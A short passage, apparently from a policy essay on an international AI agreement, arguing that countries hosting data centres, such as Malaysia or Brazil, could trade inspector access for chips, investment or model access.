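Countries that host data centres have a different kind of leverage. If these countries stayed outside the agreement, American and Chinese companies could move work there, out of inspectors' reach. Malaysia or Brazil could therefore ask for chips, investment or access to models before letting inspectors in.
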